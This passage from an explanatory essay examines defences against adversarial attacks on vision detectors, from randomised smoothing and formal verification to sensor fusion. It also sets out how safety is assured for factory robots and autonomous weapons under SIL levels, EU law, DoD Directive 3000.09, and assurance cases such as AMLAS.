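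Stronger noise allows a larger radius but destroys detail the classifier needs. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a newer version that removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying each copy. This lets engineers use an ordinary classifier, but the cleaning can introduce errors. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra cleaning steps that add fresh noise reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

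### Formal verification of small networks

Formal verification calculates what a network can output for every input in a given range, without random sampling. One quick method gives each pixel a lowest and highest value, then calculates the resulting range at every step of the network.

The quick method can fail to certify a label even when no allowed change to the pixels could alter it. Suppose two pixels, x and y, can each vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score for "tank" exceeds the score for "cat" by 0.3 + (x − y) + (y − x). The two brackets always cancel, so the lead is always 0.3. But the quick method calculates the minimum of each bracket separately. Each minimum is −0.2, so the method gives a minimum lead of −0.1 and cannot certify the label.

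An exact method avoids this by separately examining each of the linear pieces that make up many networks. Each bend between pieces that the permitted changes can cross may double the number of cases, so 50 bends could produce more than 10¹⁵. Verifiers can often rule out many cases at once, but this growth makes exact proofs better suited to small networks than to the large ones used for detection. Zhou and colleagues note that research on certified patch defences moved away from the quick method because it did not scale well.

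A small network can still be useful as a simple check on one measurement. A proof of its behaviour would cover only the range of pixel values the engineers chose, and they would still have to show that the changes caused by fog, dirt or a turned vehicle stay within that range.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also refuse to label an image that differs too much from its training data. It scores how unfamiliar the image is and, if the score exceeds a threshold, refers the image to a person or brings the machine to a safe state.

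A model's confidence score is a poor guide to whether an object is unfamiliar, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with objects outside the ImageNet list. Adversarial training doesn't necessarily fix this. In an earlier experiment described by Reznik's team, researchers designed images to make two adversarially trained models disagree. People often could not recognise anything in the images, but the models still labelled them confidently. Other methods compare the network's internal response to an image with its usual responses to training images. This can reveal a new lamp or an unusual view even when confidence is high.

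An attacker who knows how the system scores familiarity can design the patch to look familiar as well. Replayed footage would pass easily, because it shows the scene that the system scores as most familiar. The threshold can also cause false alarms in ordinary use. If a system wrongly rejected 1% of frames from a camera running at ten frames a second, it would interrupt someone every ten seconds on average.

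### Combining visible, infrared and radar data

A visible-light camera records colour and texture, an infrared camera records heat, and radar measures distance and movement, so a printed pattern that misleads the visible-light camera may not affect the other two.

One way to combine sensors is to feed all their data into a single network. This can improve detection in fog or darkness, but the network may depend mostly on one sensor, and an attack on that sensor can then change the result. The other way is to process each sensor's data separately and compare the results. This helps only if the sensors fail independently, and the system needs a rule for when the results differ.

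The comparison can include simple facts about the world, such as the typical sizes of objects. If radar puts an object 500 metres away and it spans 0.4 degrees in the image, it is about 3.5 metres wide. The system could then reject the label "cat". It could also reject cows painted on a tank if they were too small to be real. It could not reject "truck", which is a more likely error.

Infrared is not automatically a separate safeguard. In the TNO tests, attacks worked on both infrared and ordinary video when the attacker could alter the pixels. When sensors disagree, reacting to any one of them makes false alarms easier to cause, while requiring all of them to agree makes an object easier to hide.

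### What did DARPA's GARD programme achieve?

DARPA created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. DARPA (2019) said GARD would develop a new generation of defences against deception.

GARD's most tangible products are test tools. Armory is a testbed where researchers can run defences against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. GARD also used APRICOT, a public collection of photographs of printed patches (ExecutiveGov, 2021). APRICOT has 1,011 images, compared with 94,000 in Zheng and colleagues' later collection, but its patches were physically present in the scenes. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, wanted the tools to help researchers avoid common mistakes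 in testing their own defences.

The programme's two managers disagreed about how fundamental the problem is. In an article in Communications of the ACM, Siegelmann, who started GARD, argued that all deep networks share the weakness because of how engineers train them, and favoured other kinds of machine learning. Draper was less alarmed. He thought there would probably be "no silver bullet" and aimed to make attacks very difficult rather than impossible. The later patch results fit his view better than the guarantee implied by the programme's name. GARD also planned to test cross-checking several sensors, but the article gives no results.

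DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Turek, a DARPA official, as saying that the GARD programme had built state-of-the-art defences and had given some tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Turek's statement doesn't show that any fielded targeting system uses one of these defences.

### Which defence addresses which problem?

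The table compares the defences for the three ways an error can enter the system.

| Defence | Ordinary scene changes | Altered objects | False sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Little help with unusual scenes | Partial help against patches like those in training | Helps against faint changes to the pixels |
| Finding and removing patches | No, and may erase real objects | Often, unless the attacker adapts | May remove an inserted patch |
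| Certified patch defence | No | Guaranteed for some images, usually against one small patch | Same guarantee for an inserted patch, none for a replaced frame |
| Randomised smoothing | Guaranteed only for tiny changes | No guarantee for a visible patch | Guaranteed only for tiny changes |
| Formal verification | Only changes that engineers can describe exactly | Only within the range proved | Only within the range proved |
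| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Often useful | Unreliable against an attacker who knows the test | Misses replayed normal footage |
| Several types of sensor | Helps if conditions affect only some of them | Helps if the disguise affects only some of them | Helps if the data travel by separate routes |

Defences that examine a single image cannot catch a replay. Detecting one requires an authenticated link, a second sensor or a residual test. An authenticated link does not help against a printed patch, for which the best available defence is probably a patch-removal step that has survived adaptive attacks, combined with a different type of sensor. A plant where the main concerns are glare and worn lamps would gain more from steady lighting and from rejecting unfamiliar images than from patch removal or a different type of sensor.

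## What proof of safety is required before such systems are used?

A manufacturer in the European Union will soon need an independent body's approval before selling some safety components that use machine learning. A weapon needs approval only from the state that wants to use it, and that state usually keeps the evidence secret. Developers can't prove safety by testing alone in either case, because they would need too many tests and the conditions of use change.

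### What does a test without failures prove?

Suppose that a person detector finds the person in all 300 of its test images. If its true miss rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result one time in 20 satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, is 1% for 300 images. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers then correct the fault and repeat the test on the same images, a perfect result is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because they have adjusted the model to those images.

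The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a machine would have to run for about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without one. A fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night could accumulate those hours in about four months, but a change to the model would restart the count.

A bound on the overall miss rate can hide a weakness. If only 15 of the 300 images show someone crouching, a perfect result supports only a bound of 18% on the miss rate for crouching people. The overall bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. A detector that never misses anyone in clear air but misses 10% of people in steam has an overall miss rate of 0.5% if 5% of the test images contain steam, so it has a 22% chance of passing the 300-image test. If a leaking pipe later puts steam in 60% of the images, the same detector's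 miss rate rises to 6%.

A failure-rate bound based on random testing does not hold against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random. A detector that fails on one pattern in a billion would almost certainly pass a test of a million random patterns, yet an attacker needs only one that works. Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would. If they find none, they know only that their search methods did not succeed, and they cannot infer a failure rate from that.

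Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the fact that people know what they meant a model to learn but cannot be sure what it learned. They mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver made a vision system label it a mousetrap. They recommend attacking systems before use and continuing to test them afterwards.

Even an accurate test may measure the wrong task. In 2021 General Mike Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, imagined a gunner who had to identify 90% of vehicles on flash cards, and expected a well-trained algorithm could beat that score. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that a gunner also judges why something is a target and copes with rain on the lens or a broken video feed. They also want the person and the machine tested together. If the machine scores 98% and the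 gunner 88%, a gunner under fire will probably not question the machine, even when it is wrong.

### Why factories limit what the AI can cause

Safety engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. IEC 61508, the general international standard, has four levels, each with a limit on the rate of dangerous failures. The table gives the limits for functions that operate continuously or often, and the failure-free running time that would support each limit at 95% confidence.

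| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 |

To justify SIL 3, engineers use component records to calculate how often the hardware will fail, instead of running the machine for 3,420 years. They also follow prescribed methods of design and review to prevent design errors. This approach works well for a relay, which wears out at a rate they can estimate. A neural network's failure to detect a kneeling worker is closer to a design error, because the network will miss the same image every time. The failure rate of the computer's chips does not cover that error, and the usual review methods don't help much, because nobody can read through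 millions of numerical settings and check that they are right.

The common solution is to let the AI guide the machine while a conventional safety function limits the harm the machine can do. For example, a model might choose a robot arm's path while a separate controller cuts the power if the arm moves too fast or leaves its zone. The controller needs only the arm's position and speed, so it still works when the model misidentifies an object.

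This design also reduces the testing needed to prove safety. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours and the limiter fails to stop one such move in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous move gets through once in a million hours. Testing the whole system for that rate would take 3 million hours, but engineers can support the separate figures by running the AI for 3,000 hours and testing the limiter on 3,000 deliberately provoked dangerous moves. The calculation fails if the AI and the limiter share a weakness, such as reliance on the same camera.

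ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, helps engineers decide how much a design depends on AI. It sorts systems first by use. In the most demanding uses, an AI makes decisions inside the safety function. In others, it only helps engineers develop the function, or it operates outside the function and affects safety indirectly, for instance by causing more protective stops. In the least demanding use, engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function.

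The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II also needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no adequate methods are known. A small, fully analysed network might belong to class I, while a large detector would be class II at best. The report does not convert a detector's recall into a SIL, and because it is only guidance, a product cannot comply with it as it would with a standard. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

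### What will European law require?

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves, but requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The most common kind of detector uses a model whose settings the maker fixes before sale. Such a model arguably does not evolve, so the requirement may not cover it.

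Control systems must also withstand foreseeable faults and foreseeable malicious interference, which are requirements directly relevant to the failures at Buncefield and in the simulated tank. Machines with software-based safety systems must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year. After an injury, investigators could use this data to check whether a detector had missed the worker.

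The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, enable human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act names adversarial examples among the threats they must address where relevant. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Lawmakers also debated whether machinery should be covered by the Act directly or through the Machinery Regulation, but a plant engineer would need much the same evidence either way.

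The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector to factories and armies would have to meet the Act's requirements only for the factory version.

### What must the Pentagon show before it fields an autonomous weapon?

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank the candidates.

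Both kinds have to be tested realistically, including against opponents who adapt. The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break it off or ask for more instructions. The directive lists spoofing, decoys and unexpected situations among the possible causes of failure. The military also has to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests, which is the correct response to distribution shift.

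The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This is reasonable in principle, because missing a threat can also cause harm, but two programmes could both comply while accepting very different numbers of wrongful strikes. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining them. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

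Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment. A modern version of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 could fall under the second exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply.

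A detector that marks possible targets on a map, as Maven's models do, is less likely to need this senior review. If it forms part of a weapon and an operator chooses each target, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. If it is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human action. This would close part of the gap, but software that proposes targets for a person to approve would still not need senior review, even if the person approved every proposal within seconds. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

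Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

### What changed in 2026?

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and gives the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The 90 days ended in early September, and the 2023 version appears to remain the latest public text.

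Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argued that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. In his letter, Gallego (2026) adds that US forces could lose their bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there. That gives an adversary a reason to deceive a hastily fielded system into causing one.

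By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer change the requirement by revising its own directive.

The Pentagon has shortened the review process for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum signed in September. It says legal reviews should take no more than 10 days, and it bars a service from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can also give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports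 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since reissued the memorandum, so some details may differ.

A move from desert to snow can be a material change for a vision model, even if the software is identical. The rule allowing reuse of earlier test results is safe for these models only if reviewers treat such a move as a material change. Reuse makes sense for a gun or a radio, which works much the same from one base to the next.

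Leaders of a new Pentagon programme for autonomous warfare want to choose which systems to buy based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Exercises are more realistic than tests on sets of images, but there are few of them. Thirty exercises without a wrongful attack would support only the claim that such attacks occur in fewer than about one in ten exercises. Combat provides more trials, but system failures there can injure or kill people.

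Some evidence suggests that programmes do not always follow the existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent them all. A programme with no plan for monitoring would have no way to notice that its detector had stopped working in a new place. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

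### Britain's rules and the duty to review new weapons

Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight". This sits within a wider policy that promises "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. Like the American wording, this leaves the amount of control to be decided for each system. British practice differs more from American practice in the form of the evidence. The Ministry of Defence's long-standing safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires contractors to provide a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

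Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon of any kind to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, and although the United States is not, its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review.

A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target is unlawful, so lawyers reviewing a weapon guided by a detector need engineers to tell them how often, and where, the detector mistakes a bus for a tank. Article 36 does not set an acceptable error rate, specify a test method or require the result to be published. It is also unclear how much retraining turns an approved weapon into a new one. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, targets or environment go substantially beyond what officials approved. Contractors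 who retrain a model on snow scenes during a war, as they did with Maven, would have to decide quickly whether their changes required a new review.

### Attacking the whole system

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) addresses the adversary problem more directly than GARD, which mainly produced defences and test tools. SABER is assembling a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Under a plan DARPA announced in 2025, the team will attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises, using methods that include printed patches, poisoned training data and theft of the model.

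Such exercises could show whether a patch that fools a detector still changes what the vehicle does once tracking, other sensors and the operator have had a chance to correct the label. DARPA has published the programme's aims and request for proposals, but there seem to be no public results from an attack on a fielded system. Those results would be more relevant to RAND's doubts about patches than any trial with a parked Peugeot, but they may stay secret because they would also help an enemy.

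### An assurance case for a person detector

No single test is enough, so engineers in other fields combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, such as Britain's safety case. Jatho and Kroll recommend the method for military AI, noting that designers of aircraft and nuclear power plants use it. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, which adapts the method to machine learning. Its six stages cover the model's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment.

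The robot in the earlier calculation needs a separation distance of 940 mm, or 1,740 mm if the camera detects a person half a second late. In one possible design, a detector stops the robot when someone comes within 1,740 mm, and an independent laser scanner with the same response time stops it at 940 mm.

The top claim is that the robot will not strike a person who walks towards it. Under AMLAS, engineers turn this claim into a measurable requirement, such as detecting at least 99% of approaching people within half a second. Engineers also state the operating limits: this robot cell, this camera position, a range of light levels, and people who walk rather than run. The robot has to stop when conditions fall outside those limits.

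The training images should come from the same camera and include every shift, all the usual work clothes, and people who are crouching or partly hidden. The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A team that did not train the model then collects the final test approaches and keeps them from the developers. If 300 approaches, each by a different person, produce no late detections, the test supports the 99% requirement for approaches in general. The same assurance for crouching people requires 300 approaches by people who are crouching.

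If the detector misses 1% of approaches and the scanner fails in one case in 1,000, both fail together once in 100,000 approaches. At 50 approaches a day, that is about once in five and a half years, and an injury would follow only if the arm were in the person's path. If a plant considered that too frequent, it could fit a better scanner, which would be far easier than testing the detector on thousands more people. The calculation again assumes that the two failures are independent, but dark, matt clothing can reduce contrast for a camera and also reflect less of a laser's light, so the tests of both devices should include it.

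The scanner also makes the detector easy to monitor, because the system logs a miss whenever the scanner stops the robot before the camera does. A 1% miss rate would produce three or four logged misses a week. If there were ten in a week, the plant could stop relying on the detector and find out what had changed.

The table compares this case with one for a detector that proposes tanks as targets.

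| Part of the case | Person detector | Targeting detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A person is near the robot | The object is a tank and a lawful target |
| Operating limits | One cell with controlled light | Terrain and weather that the enemy helps to choose |
| Data | Staff can film the real workplace | Few images of enemy vehicles as they will appear in the war |
| Model tests | Testers know where each person stood | Testers can check known vehicles, but not future disguises |
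| Monitoring | Scanner reveals missed people | Nobody may ever learn of a missed tank or a wrongful strike |
| Fallback | Stop the robot | Hold fire, which can be dangerous under attack |

The hardest claim to support in a safety case is that the system can identify lawful targets, because an image seldom shows whether a tank is one. An honest safety case would claim only that the system can recognize a tank and would leave the judgment of lawfulness to people, whose performance would then need its own evidence.

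Even the narrower claim needs a great deal of testing. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, striking was justified only if the model raised no more than one false alert among the 9,900 that were not tanks. To support that rate at 95% confidence, testers would need to run the model on about 29,700 non-tank vehicles without a single false alert, and repeat the test for each new kind of terrain. A safe fallback is sometimes easier to provide than it seems, because holding fire is as good a safe state as a stopped robot when the analyst has time to wait.

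### Can an assurance case become paperwork?

The best-known warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had treated it as a formality. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left many of the hazards unresolved.

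A safety case for a machine-learning system could go wrong in the same way, perhaps more easily. A team assigned to argue that a detector is safe will look for evidence that it is, and a long list of accuracy figures looks convincing to a manager who doesn't know that every image came from the same sunny week. For this reason, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

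Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod inquiry did not recommend abandoning them. Haddon-Cave wanted them shorter, clearer and focused on the real risks. Without a written argument, the same false assumption would still have existed, but it would have been harder for the inquiry to find. This reply is convincing only if someone outside the project looks for flaws in the safety case and can stop the system's use. For the robot cell, that person could require a test of the detector on a kneeling worker in dark overalls. A weapons programme could give the same power to reviewers who have security clearance and do not answer to the programme's managers, so secrecy is a poor reason to forgo outside review.
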